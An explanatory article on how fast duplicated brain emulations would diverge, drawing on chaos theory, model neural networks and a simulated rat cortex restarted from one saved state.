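# How quickly copied minds diverge after duplication

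## What it means to copy a mind and for the copies to diverge

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a mind as software. Researchers would scan a particular brain in fine detail, build a computer model from the scan, and run the model, which should then behave much as that brain would have. Nobody has done this with a human brain. Much of the interest in the idea comes from the fact that software can be copied. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap whose definitions researchers still use, thought the economic impact of copyable brains could be immense. An engineer could save the complete state of a running emulation and load it on a second machine, creating two minds with a single past, though it is harder to predict how long they would stay alike.

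A brain works through neurons, cells that pass electrical signals to one another. In the usual simplified account, given in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026), a neuron adds up its inputs until it reaches a threshold, then sends out a spike, a brief electrical pulse. The spike travels down the neuron's output fibre to a synapse, the junction with another neuron, where it pushes the next cell towards or away from its own threshold. Synapses also change in strength with use, which is a large part of how brains learn.

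The saved state of an emulation would have to record at least the voltage of every neuron, the strength of every synapse, any spike still on its way, and whatever slower chemistry the model includes. Starting two copies from that state is like loading the same saved game twice. Both runs begin from the same position and diverge when the player first makes a different move.

The economist Robin Hanson has worked out the social side of copying minds in the most detail. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes a society of emulations, or "ems", in which a new copy starts with exactly the same memories and mental habits as the old one but has different experiences from then on. Ems can afford to store an archive copy at least every five minutes of subjective time. They do most of their work through short-lived copies that begin with the working day and end or retire with it, often after a task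 of about an hour. Only divergence within a day matters for these copies, while the relevant span is decades for a copy that goes on to its own career.

### Emulation, simulation and chaos

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish simulation, which reproduces a system's outward results, from emulation, which also reproduces the internal chain of causes that leads to them, at some chosen level of detail. They call an emulation of one particular mind a person emulation.

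In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) keep the distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The distinction matters for copies because any difference in an emulation's behaviour has to arise from spikes and synapses, as it would in a brain. Evidence from real brains is therefore relevant to how quickly copies diverge.

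In a footnote, Sandberg and Bostrom also give a strict mathematical version. Write x(t) for the complete state of a system at time t and I for its inputs, and let a fixed rule f produce the next state:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

A second system, with state X(t) and rule F, simulates the first if it produces the same output to within a set tolerance when given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a relabelling of the states.

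A chaotic system follows fixed rules, but tiny differences in its state grow exponentially. It fails this test because any error in the starting state eventually carries the model outside the tolerance. The footnote cites work showing that a system of only three neurons can be chaotic. According to the footnote, the brain very plausibly contains chaotic dynamics, and if so, nobody can strictly simulate it.

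Sandberg and Bostrom then tentatively suggest a softer standard. Brains contain a good deal of noise, or random variation within the nervous system, and people still have meaningful thoughts. If a model's errors were smaller than that noise, an observer could not in practice tell the emulation's behaviour from something the original might have done. The footnote gives no figure for the noise, so the standard is more a rough guide than a test. Even if emulations met it, they would not necessarily behave identically. Sandberg and Bostrom expect them to differ from each other and from the original because of noise or chaos, while staying within the range one would expect of the original under the same conditions.

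### Copy against brain, and copy against copy

That last statement covers two easily confused comparisons. The first is between an emulation and the biological brain it came from, and the second is between two emulations resumed from the same saved state. The speed at which copies diverge concerns only the second.

An emulation would differ from the original brain from the start, because the scan would miss some details and the model would simplify others. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, neuroscientists do not yet know which biological details a faithful emulation needs. The candidates include glia (brain cells other than neurons), direct electrical junctions between neurons, and the chemicals that adjust the activity of whole circuits. Researchers usually could not compare the emulation with a living original, because mapping a brain's wiring at the level of synapses requires dead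 tissue, which technicians cut into slices often only tens of nanometres thick.

None of these faults makes two copies of the same scan differ, because both copies inherit them. An emulation could be a poor likeness of the person and still match its own copy perfectly.

In the notation above, both copies follow the same rule and start from exactly the same state. Chaos amplifies existing differences, so it cannot separate two copies that have none. The footnote's argument, which is sound for a brain and its emulation, therefore does not show that two copies must diverge. They diverge only if something else introduces an initial difference between them.

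### Where the first difference comes from

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson writes that immediately after copying, the mental states on the two machines would evolve identically except for errors, differences in input from their surroundings, and differences in the random fluctuations of a fault-prone emulation process.

Different inputs are the most obvious source of divergence and, for copies that have jobs to do, the hardest to avoid. In Hanson's scenario, each copy learns its assigned role right after the copying. One hears that it will continue its old life and another that it will start a new one, so they diverge within moments. Smaller differences would also make copies diverge. In *Help Me Imagine*, a blog post Hanson wrote while preparing the book, someone makes a hundred exact copies of a close-knit working community and spreads them around the world, where each copy has slightly different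 customers and local geography.

An error is a hardware fault, such as a memory chip flipping a single stored bit, that alters the state of one copy at one moment. Such errors may be rare and their immediate effects tiny, but in a chaotic system one tiny change is enough to make the copies start to diverge.

Hanson attributes random fluctuations to imperfect hardware, but an emulation might also include randomness on purpose. Real synapses sometimes fail to transmit a spike, and a modeller who wanted to imitate this would have the program draw random numbers. A programmer can choose whether two copies draw the same numbers. If they do, this randomness would not make them differ, but otherwise they would differ at a great many synapses from the first step.

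An operator could in principle remove each source of divergence by giving the copies identical virtual surroundings, correcting hardware errors and controlling the random numbers, so divergence is partly a design decision. It is also the likely default, because most reasons for wanting a second copy involve giving it something different to do.

### Spikes, actions and character

Two copies of a mind can differ greatly in one respect and be indistinguishable in another. Suppose a translator exists as an emulation, and an operator copies her just as a client phones to ask whether she can deliver a long contract by Friday. Both copies hear the same words in the same voice, but a few synapses behave differently in one of them.

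The first result is microscopic divergence, a growing difference in the copies' voltages and spike times. A neuron in one copy fires a few milliseconds later than its counterpart, which changes the timing of the neurons that receive its spike, and the difference spreads. This need not be visible from outside. Both copies may say "Friday is fine" in the same tone, because of the same habits, even though the details of their spikes are quite different.

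Behavioural divergence is a growing difference in what the copies say, choose and do. For example, one copy of a translator might accept a job while the other offers to ring back. A slight disturbance could cause this if the decision was finely balanced, but if she never turns down this client, even large microscopic differences might not change her answer. How soon the copies first act differently therefore depends on the situation as well as on the brain.

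Dispositional divergence is a growing difference in memory, skills, temperament and vulnerability to stress. The translator who took the job works through three nights, makes a serious mistake and loses the client. A year later she dreads deadlines and sleeps badly, while her copy does neither. Most behavioural differences would have much smaller lasting effects. If one copy had said "fine" and the other "no problem", the only difference a week later might be a trivial one in memory. A lasting difference can also stay hidden until something reveals it. For example, the two translators might seem equally calm until the next impossible deadline.

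A figure for how fast copies diverge would therefore mean little without the level it refers to, and a measurement at one level is poor evidence about another. In work described in *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026), Tuthill and three colleagues connected the wiring diagram of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between the two. The hybrid walked very much like a fly, although its wiring came from an animal that has no legs. The experiment concerns how well models match animals, but the same caution applies to copied minds, because two copies that act alike may already differ a good deal inside.

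Hanson expects newly copied teams to develop distinct cultures quickly, an early difference in behaviour that would become lasting. He leaves open whether a copy's sense of shared identity would fade gradually or in steps as the copies grew apart.

### Brain emulation in late 2026

No one has yet produced a faithful emulation of a whole brain, even a small one. Zanichelli and colleagues rated the existing models of worms, fish, flies, mice and humans on ten features and found none that scored well on all of them. Fruit fly models have advanced most visibly since then. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a model of 139,255 fly neurons walking and grooming in a simulated body, though Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) notes that the model cannot form memories. In September, as Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes, a collaboration with the Janelia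 research campus published a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the largest brain map so far. It contains 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. Amateurs soon had the map "playing" video games, which led Mineault to insist that "we have not uploaded flies." The map counts the synapses between neurons but omits their exact strengths and delays, and many of the demonstrations relied on extra training. At human scale, Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, describes a 2024 simulation at Fudan University with all 86 billion neurons, which ran at 1/120th of natural speed for about five minutes of brain time. Its designers had to guess the wiring from a coarse MRI scan and gave each neuron several times fewer synapses than a real one has. Researchers at Stanford now plan to spend five years collecting data for a "digital twin" of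 the human brain, though The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes doubts about the project's feasibility. Schons thinks a human emulation is likely within a few decades, but not within a few years.

Experimenters can already use these models to study part of the question by saving the state of a simulated circuit, restarting it with a small change and watching its spikes diverge from those of the original run. A model with fixed synapses, like the Eon fly, cannot store lasting effects of what happens to it, so it cannot show dispositional divergence. Evidence for that has to come from living animals and people.

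### Why the speed matters

One practical reason to care about how quickly copies diverge is the risk that they all break down at once, meaning that they lastingly lose the ability to function. Suppose an emulation has a hidden weakness that makes it break down after some months of monotonous work, and a firm depends on a thousand copies of it, all with the same weakness. If the copies run in lockstep, passing through the same states in the same order, they all fail at the same instant and none can stand in for the others. Restarting them from an earlier saved state helps only if something in the second run is different, since the same state with the same inputs leads to the same collapse.

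If the copies have drifted apart, some may fail before others, and the first failure becomes a warning. *Help Me Imagine* gives the example of a few copies of a person suddenly running away, which might make all the copies of that person's spouse start to worry. The warning is most useful when the copies are still similar enough for one to be a guide to the rest, and the failures are far enough apart in time for somebody to act.

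Fast divergence in spiking would not by itself provide that interval. Batteries from one production run differ in many microscopic ways but can still go flat within the same week, because the same thing drains them all. Similarly, a strain that wore down every copy at about the same rate could break them all at around the same time, even if their spike patterns had all differed since the first second after duplication.

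## Theory: how fast small differences grow in a network of neurons

The spikes of two copies can come to differ within a second only if something makes a very small difference grow very quickly. Chaos theory describes how fast such differences grow and under what conditions they shrink. In model networks of neurons, they can do either.

### The growth law

Take two runs of the same emulation whose states differ very slightly. Both follow the rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) with the same inputs I. Write v(t) for the list of differences between them, with one entry for each voltage or other variable. As long as these differences are small, doubling them doubles their effect one step later, so each step amounts to a multiplication:

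v(t+1) = M(t) v(t)

The matrix M(t) contains the strength of each variable's effect on every variable at the next step. Repeatedly multiplying by such matrices stretches some differences and shrinks others. Clark (2026), in *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks*, describes how a tiny ball of possible starting states turns into an ellipsoid, with each axis growing or shrinking exponentially at its own rate, called a Lyapunov exponent. Almost any small difference lies partly along the fastest-growing axis, and that part soon becomes much larger than the rest. The largest exponent therefore determines how fast small differences grow, and the Lyapunov time T is one divided by it.

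Let d be the overall size of the difference. In a chaotic system it grows, on average, by d/T per unit of time. A quantity that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, so if the difference starts at d0, then

d(t) = d0 · exp(t/T)

To find how long it takes to reach some large difference D, set d(t) equal to D, divide by d0 and take the natural logarithm of both sides:

t = T · ln(D/d0)

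Suppose, for illustration, that T is 20 milliseconds and D is measured as a fraction of the network's normal range, so that at D = 1 the two states differ about as much as two unrelated moments of activity. A starting difference of one part in a thousand (10^-3) would reach D = 1 in 20 ms × 6.9, or about 0.14 seconds. A starting difference of 10^-16, roughly the size of a rounding error in ordinary computer arithmetic, would take 20 ms × 36.8, or about 0.74 seconds.

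Greater precision therefore delays divergence very little. The second pair of runs began ten trillion times closer together but stayed similar for only 0.6 seconds longer. Each extra decimal place of agreement adds 46 milliseconds. For two runs to stay similar for an hour, their starting states would have to agree to about 78,000 decimal places.

A steady stream of small disturbances also makes the runs diverge only slightly sooner than a single one, because the first disturbance has the longest time to grow. If an equal disturbance arrived every 20 milliseconds, and all of them pushed in the same direction, the runs would reach D about 9 milliseconds sooner than with the first disturbance alone.

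A starting difference of exactly zero never grows, because any matrix multiplied by zero gives zero. But in this example, a difference of just 10^-16 makes the copies diverge in less than a second.

The value of T for a working brain is unknown, and there may be no single value. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), a survey of earlier research, reports measurements of how long uncertainty takes to double. The doubling time was about 5 to 10 milliseconds for cells in the inferior olive, a structure in the brainstem, in guinea pigs, and 0.3 to 0.5 seconds for electrical recordings from the scalp during epileptic seizures. Dividing by ln 2 converts these figures to Lyapunov times of about 7 to 14 milliseconds and 0.4 to 0.7 seconds. A difference of 10^-16 would then take between a quarter and half a second to become large in the inferior olive, and between 16 and 27 seconds during a seizure.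 According to AI Impacts, researchers disagree about whether scalp recordings of normal waking activity show chaos or merely noise. Restarting a detailed simulated circuit from a saved state gives a more direct measurement, but the simpler models below are better for understanding why the differences grow.

### Whether the starting difference can be exactly zero

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), an essay on physics and free will, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives a reason to doubt that anyone could copy a biological brain exactly. According to the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, no physical process can duplicate an arbitrary unknown quantum state, and the molecules of a brain are in unknown quantum states. Measuring a state first does not help, because measurement generally disturbs it and reveals only part of it. If a molecular event, such as the opening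 of one channel in a cell membrane, can tip a neuron over its threshold, chaos could amplify that event until it affected a choice. A copy without the original's exact molecular details, which no scanner could supply, might then choose differently.

Aaronson offers this as a possibility that future science might confirm or rule out. Much depends on whether molecular details affect spikes. According to AI Impacts, they might not if the brain is not chaotic at some intermediate scale, because the jostling of individual atoms and proteins would average out there and leave neural firing predictable. A scan could then omit the molecular details without losing anything that matters for behaviour.

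Even if Aaronson is right, the limit applies to copying a brain into software, not to copying the software afterwards. A saved state is a finite list of bits, and a computer can read each bit without disturbing it, write the same value elsewhere and check that the two match. The no-cloning theorem does not forbid this, because the bits have definite values that the computer can measure. A second run of an emulation can therefore start from exactly the same state as the first.

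*A theory of neural emulators* (Mitelut, 2024) proposes training models on recordings of an animal's brain activity and behaviour until they predict both, without requiring them to reproduce the brain's wiring. Its "model system divergence" hypothesis concerns how to judge such a model. Mitelut points out that nervous systems are noisy and chaotic, so two systems with identical connection strengths and starting states can still follow very different paths. If a trained model strays from the true system no further than two perfect versions of that system stray from each other, measurements of their activity cannot show which is which. Researchers would have to choose a threshold for "accurate enough" by experiment.

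This resembles Sandberg and Bostrom's suggestion that an emulation need only keep its errors below the brain's own noise. Mitelut supports the hypothesis with schematic curves rather than a simulation, and so gives no figure for the speed of divergence. The hypothesis is still compatible with the growth law if the noise differs between the two systems, so it applies to digital copies only if they draw different random numbers. The network's properties then determine what happens to the first small difference.

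### Why balanced networks can be chaotic

The simplest network known to amplify such differences dates from 1988. In *Chaos in random neural networks*, Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers (1988) studied a large number of model neurons with random connections, some exciting their targets and others inhibiting them. The model leaves out individual spikes and gives each neuron a smoothly varying activity x, which changes according to

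dx_i/dt = −x_i + Σ_j J_ij φ(x_j)

The term −x_i is a leak that pulls neuron i back towards rest. The sum is the input from the other neurons, where J_ij is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i, and φ converts activity into a firing rate that cannot exceed a maximum. The typical strength of the connections is set by g. When g is below 1, the leak is stronger than the feedback through the connections, so any disturbance fades and the network falls silent. When g is above 1, the feedback strengthens some patterns of activity faster than the leak weakens them. The maximum firing rate stops the activity from growing without limit, so in a large network it continues as irregular, chaotic fluctuations.

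The paper left open how many different directions small differences can grow in within such a network. Clark solved the problem in October 2026, working with the AI models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The number of these directions is proportional to the number of neurons, while the distribution of growth rates approaches a fixed shape as the network gets larger. Within this model, enlarging a network from a hundred thousand neurons to a billion would give small differences many more ways to grow but would hardly change the Lyapunov time. If real circuits behaved similarly, we could learn something about a whole brain by simulating a small piece of one.

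Networks of spiking neurons have a further source of sensitivity. Neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, fire very irregularly, even though each receives input through roughly 1,000 to 10,000 synapses. If those inputs were largely independent, their random variations should average out and the neuron should spike regularly. In *Chaos in neuronal networks with balanced excitatory and inhibitory activity* (1996), van Vreeswijk and Sompolinsky explained the irregularity by a balance between strong excitation and strong inhibition. The two nearly cancel, so the average input is too weak to make the neuron fire, and it spikes only when a chance fluctuation lifts it over the threshold. This balance arises without fine-tuning in large networks with relatively few but strong connections.

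A neuron in this condition is often close to threshold, where one input more or less can decide whether it fires. Its spike or silence then changes the input to many other neurons that are also close to threshold. Van Vreeswijk and Sompolinsky's model neurons were either on or off, so the smallest possible disturbance was to switch a single one. *How Chaotic is the Balanced State?* (Jahnke, Memmesheimer and Timme, 2013) recounts that this made the network diverge from its undisturbed run faster than exponentially, so the growth law would underestimate the speed. The external input in this model can be constant, so copies could amplify a difference between them even in identical surroundings.

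### Networks in which small differences die out

A network can fire irregularly without being chaotic. *Stable Irregular Dynamics in Complex Neural Networks* (Jahnke, Memmesheimer and Timme, 2007) analysed spiking networks in which every connection is inhibitory. The neurons fired as irregularly as in a balanced chaotic network, yet two runs with sufficiently similar starting states grew more alike.

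The reason lies in what happens when a spike arrives. Suppose that the timing of the receiving neuron differs between the two runs by Δ_i, and the timing of the sending neuron by Δ_j. After the spike, the receiver's new timing difference is

c·Δ_i + (1 − c)·Δ_j

where c lies between 0 and 1. This is a weighted average, so it can never exceed the larger of the two earlier differences. If c is 0.8, for example, a receiver that was 1 millisecond late and hears from a sender that was exactly on time ends up 0.8 milliseconds late. Repeated averaging spreads through the network until every neuron has the same shift. The two runs then produce the same pattern of spikes, one perhaps a tiny moment behind the other.

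The averaging works only as long as the spikes occur in the same order in both runs. Two spikes sometimes fall so close together that a small shift swaps them. Jahnke and colleagues estimated that after n events, the narrowest gap so far has shrunk in proportion to 1/n, whereas the disturbance shrinks exponentially. A small enough disturbance therefore stays smaller than the gaps and never changes the order. If copied minds behaved this way, a rounding error in one copy could disappear.

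The cortex probably does not work this way throughout, because it contains many excitatory neurons. In *How Chaotic is the Balanced State?*, the same three researchers replaced some of the inhibitory connections with excitatory ones. The network stayed stable with a few excitatory connections but became chaotic with too many. Making the synapses respond more slowly also made the network chaotic, even with inhibition alone. Firing looked just as irregular in the stable networks as in the chaotic ones, so irregular spikes in a recording do not show whether small differences are growing or shrinking.

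How fast small differences grow also depends on the choice of model neuron. The stable networks used "leaky" neurons, whose voltage climbs more slowly as it nears the threshold. *Dynamics and computation in mixed networks containing neurons that accelerate towards spiking* (2018) cites work in which otherwise similar networks became chaotic when the neurons followed a quadratic rule, under which the voltage speeds up before a spike. In another set of simulations, reported in *Dynamical Entropy Production in Spiking Neuron Networks in the Balanced State* (2010), purely inhibitory networks were chaotic, and excitatory feedback intensified the chaos. Two emulation designs might therefore reproduce ordinary brain activity about equally well and still differ in how quickly their copies diverge.

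Even a stable network can be sensitive to a larger disturbance. Monteforte and Wolf (2011), in *Reservoirs of Stability*, simulated inhibitory networks of up to 100,000 leaky neurons, which typically had 1,000 inputs each and fired an average of 10 spikes per second. Tiny changes in the neurons' states faded within tens of milliseconds. When the researchers deleted one spike, the neurons that should have received it lost a little inhibition, and some fired early. Those extra spikes inhibited other neurons, so the network as a whole soon produced just one extra spike to replace the missing one, and the average firing rate barely changed. But the detailed states of the disturbed and undisturbed runs separated exponentially, at a rate of about 0.9 times the number of input spikes each neuron received per second. With 10,000 input spikes per second, this gives an effective Lyapunov time of about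 a tenth of a millisecond, far shorter than the 20 milliseconds of the worked example.

Monteforte and Wolf picture each path through the network's possible states as surrounded by a narrow tube. A disturbance that stays inside the tube dies out, but one that crosses the wall puts the network on a different path that quickly diverges from the original. The width of the tubes is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of neurons, so with the same number of inputs per neuron, a network of 86 billion neurons would have tubes roughly 3,000 times narrower than one of 10,000.

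When a synapse fails to transmit once, the effect also shrinks as the network grows, at the same rate as the tube, so the chance that one such failure starts a divergence does not depend on the network's size. A brain-sized emulation that imitated unreliable synapses would have an enormous number of failures every second. If two copies drew separate random numbers for these failures, at least one would almost certainly push the copies apart very soon, even in a network that could absorb a rounding error.

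### The effect of shared input

The networks discussed so far run by themselves or under steady input. A person listening to speech or watching traffic receives a strong, changing signal, and two copies in identical virtual surroundings would receive the same signal. Such a signal can reduce or even eliminate the chaos.

Rajan, Abbott and Sompolinsky (2009), in *Stimulus-Dependent Suppression of Chaos in Recurrent Neural Networks*, gave a rhythmic input to every neuron in a network of the 1988 type, with 1,000 neurons and g = 1.5. A weak input at 4 cycles per second added a ripple to the chaotic activity. When they made the input five times stronger, the chaos vanished and every neuron followed the rhythm. At that strength, the input eliminated chaos only between about 3 and 7 cycles per second. An input at 20 cycles per second had to be more than twice as strong to eliminate it.

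Even an input that does not completely overwhelm the network can reduce the feedback that amplifies differences, because it pushes neurons towards the flat parts of their response curves, where a small change in what they receive has little effect on how much they fire. A constant input can do the same. Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman (2026), in *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings*, calculated that with g = 3 the chaotic fluctuations shrink steadily as the input becomes stronger and disappear at a critical strength.

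Two slightly different copies that receive the same signal synchronise if the largest Lyapunov exponent under that signal is negative, as *Internal Reliability of Coupled Kuramoto-Sakaguchi Phase Oscillators* (2026) explains for systems driven by the same noise. If the exponent is positive, they move apart. A strong common experience could therefore in principle bring the momentary activity of two copies back together after their spiking has diverged, but it would not erase any different memories they had formed in the meantime.

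There are good reasons not to expect this across a whole brain. The rhythmic input in Rajan and colleagues' model reached every neuron, but eyes and ears send signals directly to only some of the brain's neurons. In *Suppression of chaos in a partially driven recurrent neural network*, Takasu and Aoyagi (2023) found that if the share of neurons receiving input falls below a critical value, even very strong input cannot stop the chaos. That critical value depends only on how strong the chaos was before the input. Rajan and colleagues expected variability in real brains to be lowest, but not zero, when the input has a frequency of a few cycles per second, because real neurons have other sources of noise.

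In *Internal reliability and anti-reliability in dynamical networks* (2025), researchers added a replica of one unit, or of a group of units, to a network and fed it exactly the signals that the original received from the rest of the network. In a recurrent neural network, a replica of a single unit always stayed in step with its original, but a replica of a sufficiently large group always diverged from its original. A large circuit may therefore respond unreliably even when each of its neurons responds quite dependably to its input, because the circuit generates much of its own input.

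A chaotic network can still respond precisely some of the time. *Chaos and reliability in balanced spiking networks with temporal drive* (2012) simulated balanced networks with positive Lyapunov exponents and gave them the same changing input repeatedly. In some periods, an individual neuron's spike times were nearly the same from one repeat to the next, and in others they varied widely. Two copies watching the same film might similarly share some well-timed spikes at a sudden event, then differ in timing again during a quiet scene, without their complete states ever matching.

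### Where the growth stops

The difference grows exponentially only while it is small compared with the network's normal fluctuations. It then levels off, or saturates, because voltages and firing rates stay within limits.

The level at which this happens follows from the same kind of two-copy calculation that Clark uses to find the growth rate. Let σ² be the average squared size of a neuron's fluctuations, and let ρ be the correlation between the same neuron's activity in the two copies. Then

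average squared difference = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

Identical copies have ρ = 1 and a difference of zero. As chaos separates them, ρ falls towards zero and the average squared difference rises towards 2σ², where it levels off. At that point, knowing one copy's activity at a given moment no longer helps to predict the other's.

Zhao and colleagues describe a network's activity under constant input as a cloud of states. The average response to the input sets the centre of the cloud, and the chaotic fluctuations determine its size and shape. Two diverged copies move along different paths through the same cloud. Similarly, two weather forecasts that start almost alike may differ completely for a day three weeks ahead, but both will still be plausible for the place and season.

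Engelken, Wolf and Abbott, in *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks*, found that chaotic activity occupies far fewer dimensions than the network has neurons. Clark puts the number of dimensions below about a tenth of the number of neurons in the continuous-time version of the model. Zhao and colleagues showed that random networks can match the number of dimensions seen in recordings from primate motor cortex. This is weak evidence that the cortex is wired like a random network, because the recordings are so short that many kinds of network would fit them.

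Chaos therefore alters the network's path without changing the range of states it visits. Quantities that depend on the whole population can stay almost the same while individual spikes differ completely. Van Vreeswijk and Sompolinsky's balanced network was chaotic, yet it responded proportionally to changes in external input. Two copies with unrelated spike patterns could still perform an action at much the same moment if it depends on the average activity of many neurons, but they might not if it depends on a few neurons near a tipping point.

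### Why lasting differences remain undecided

The networks described above all have fixed connections, so, like the Eon fly, they cannot show dispositional divergence. The connections and the input together determine the shape of the cloud. If learning changed the connections differently in the two copies, the copies would no longer share one cloud, and saturation would not limit how far apart they could drift.

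How far the copies then diverge depends on how learning responds to scrambled activity. Most differences may average out. If experience strengthens a synapse by one unit on each of 10,000 occasions, and chance activity adds or removes another unit each time, independently in each copy, the shared change is 10,000 units. The random changes partly cancel, so the typical difference between the copies is only about 141 units, the square root of 2 × 10,000. The synapse would have nearly the same strength in both copies, despite their very different spike histories.

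The opposite can happen if a change reinforces itself. Suppose a slightly stronger synapse makes one thought a little more likely, and having the thought strengthens the synapse again. A small early difference would then grow, perhaps over weeks rather than milliseconds, until the copies had different habits. The growth law would apply again, this time to connection strengths, but with a completely different T that could not be found by measuring spike times.

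The two copies may also not share one cloud of states. Clark assumes, as is usual in numerical studies, that the network has a single long-run distribution of states. But according to AI Impacts, chaotic activity in nervous systems often has several possible regimes, and different starting points can lead to very different ones. Two copies with identical synapses could then settle into distinct patterns of activity, and learning might make the difference permanent. Clark leaves the growth of differences in connection strengths during learning to future work, so theory does not yet provide a Lyapunov time for differences in character.

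## Simulated cortex restarted twice from one saved state

The closest anyone has come to an experiment on copied minds is a simulation of a piece of rat cortex. In *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (2019), Nolte, Reimann and colleagues saved the simulation's complete state and resumed it twice.

### Two runs from one saved state

The Blue Brain Project in Switzerland built the model using data from two-week-old rats. The model represents a small circuit in the part of the cortex that handles touch. It has 31,346 neurons, each with a realistic branching shape, and about 36 million synapses.

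The model uses random numbers to simulate four kinds of neural noise. A synapse may fail to release its chemical messenger when a spike arrives, or may release some when no spike has arrived. In 1,137 inhibitory neurons of types that fire irregularly in real tissue, some of the channels that let potassium through the cell membrane open and close at random. Every neuron also receives a steady current with a very weak random component.

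Nolte and colleagues ran the circuit without sensory input, saved every variable, and resumed the simulation twice with different random seeds. They did this for 40 saved states. Each pair of runs was like two copies that share a past but whose synapses fail at different moments.

The researchers measured the distance between the runs by averaging the voltage differences between matching neurons over the whole circuit. They compared this with the distance between runs that had started from different saved states. The distance between the two copies passed half that level within 20 milliseconds. The correlation between their voltages, which measures whether they rise and fall together, dropped about twice as fast.

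The researchers put both measures on a scale of similarity, s, where 1 means identical and 0 means no more alike than unrelated runs. Over the first 40 milliseconds, similarity fell roughly as

s(t) = exp(−t/τ)

with τ = 22.7 milliseconds for distance and 11.5 milliseconds for correlation. After 20 milliseconds, the formula gives a similarity of 41% by distance and 18% by correlation. It fits less well later on. By distance, it would leave about 1% after 100 milliseconds and practically nothing after 400, but the researchers could still detect a small trace of the common origin for about 400 milliseconds. In the correlation, the trace lasted about 200 milliseconds. After that, the copies' voltages were no more alike than those of the same circuit at two unrelated moments.

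These time constants describe how quickly two runs lose their similarity while noise keeps adding new differences throughout the circuit. The distance between the runs therefore rises steeply at first and then levels off. The constants are not Lyapunov times, which describe how a single tiny difference grows by itself, and the closeness of 22.7 milliseconds to the Lyapunov time of 20 milliseconds in the earlier worked example is a coincidence.

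How many spikes each neuron fired was more predictable than when it fired them. If a neuron fired at random at an average of nine spikes per second, its count would typically vary by about three from one second to the next. The counts of most neurons in the model varied much less than they would with random firing. Nolte and colleagues think this is because neurons become harder to excite after firing and synapses weaken temporarily with use, both of which pull the count back towards its average. Two copies could therefore have quite different spike times but similar numbers of spikes over a second.

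### Unreliable synapses as the main cause

To find out which kind of noise mattered most, the researchers gave each kind its own random seed, so that they could vary one kind between the two runs and keep the others the same. When only the synaptic failures differed, the runs diverged almost as fast as when all the noise differed. They diverged much more slowly when only the potassium channels or only the injected current differed, but ended up about equally far apart. Synaptic noise had the greater effect even in the 1,137 neurons with random channels.

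Synapses have such a large effect because they are so unreliable. Nolte and colleagues cite an estimate that, in a living brain, a synapse between two large neurons in layer 5 of the cortex releases its messenger for only about 10% of the spikes that reach it. Suppose the same spike reaches this synapse in two copies that draw separate random numbers. The chance of release is 1 − 0.9², or 19%, in at least one copy, but only 0.1², or 1%, in both. So of the spikes that cause release in either copy, only about one in nineteen causes it in both.

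Another experiment separated the noise from the feedback that amplifies it. The researchers recorded all the spikes in one run and then played them back to each neuron's synapses, so that a neuron's response no longer affected other neurons. Noise still made the voltages diverge quickly, but they did not end up as far apart as in the connected network, where feedback between neurons accounts for the extra distance. Two runs can therefore lose much of their similarity quickly without chaos, which is another reason not to treat the fitted constants as Lyapunov times.

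The model leaves out some sources of noise, including the random opening and closing of ion channels in most neurons, direct electrical junctions between neurons, and signals from glia. Nolte and colleagues injected random currents of different strengths and estimated that a missing source would have to move a neuron's voltage by about 1 millivolt to speed up the divergence noticeably. The model could also be too noisy, because in it a synapse releases at most one packet of neurotransmitter at a time. Real synapses may release several, which would make them more reliable.

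### One extra spike with the random numbers fixed

Nolte and colleagues also gave both runs the same random numbers and disturbed one of them slightly, 0.1 milliseconds after restarting.

In one set of runs, a single extra spike in one of the 31,346 neurons was the only disturbance. The network still diverged rapidly from its undisturbed run, though more slowly than when the synapses failed independently, and the final voltage difference was similar in both cases.

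In another set of simulations, every neuron received a current of one picoampere, a trillionth of an ampere, for 0.1 milliseconds, which was close to the smallest disturbance the software could register. The researchers counted only about 108 neurons whose spike times changed, though this count must refer to the pulse's effect before the network amplified it. Most of the shifted spikes moved by less than 0.05 milliseconds. About three neurons gained or lost a spike, and the first such change typically came about a quarter of a second after the restart. Yet the network eventually diverged about as far as it did with full noise.

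When the researchers repeated these tests with the recorded spikes, so that neurons could not influence one another, the extra spike and the pulse had only small, brief effects. The circuit is therefore chaotic in the sense of the growth law, and feedback between its neurons makes a negligible disturbance grow into complete divergence.

The extra spike might have caused divergence partly through the model's random numbers. Each synapse used the next number from its list whenever a spike arrived, so after one extra spike, its later numbers no longer matched those used by the same synapse in the other run. To rule this out, the researchers repeated the test with synapses that used no random numbers to transmit spikes, and the networks diverged in much the same way.

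Copies of an emulation designed like this could draw different random numbers for the same events after a single stray spike, even if they started with the same seed.

### Identical sensory input

The runs described so far had no sensory input. Nolte and colleagues also gave the circuit a signal from the thalamus, which relays sensory information to the cortex. The signal was a set of spikes that other researchers had recorded from anaesthetised rats while moving the animals' whiskers. Both copies received identical spikes, although the synapses that carried them into the cortex could still fail at random.

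When the researchers restarted the circuit 100 milliseconds after the signal began, plots of the whole population's spikes looked almost the same in both runs for much longer than 20 milliseconds, but the voltages of individual neurons diverged at about the usual rate. It made little difference whether the researchers restarted the circuit before, at or after the start of the signal. The shared input had therefore not overcome the chaos in the way that a strong rhythm does in Rajan and colleagues' model.

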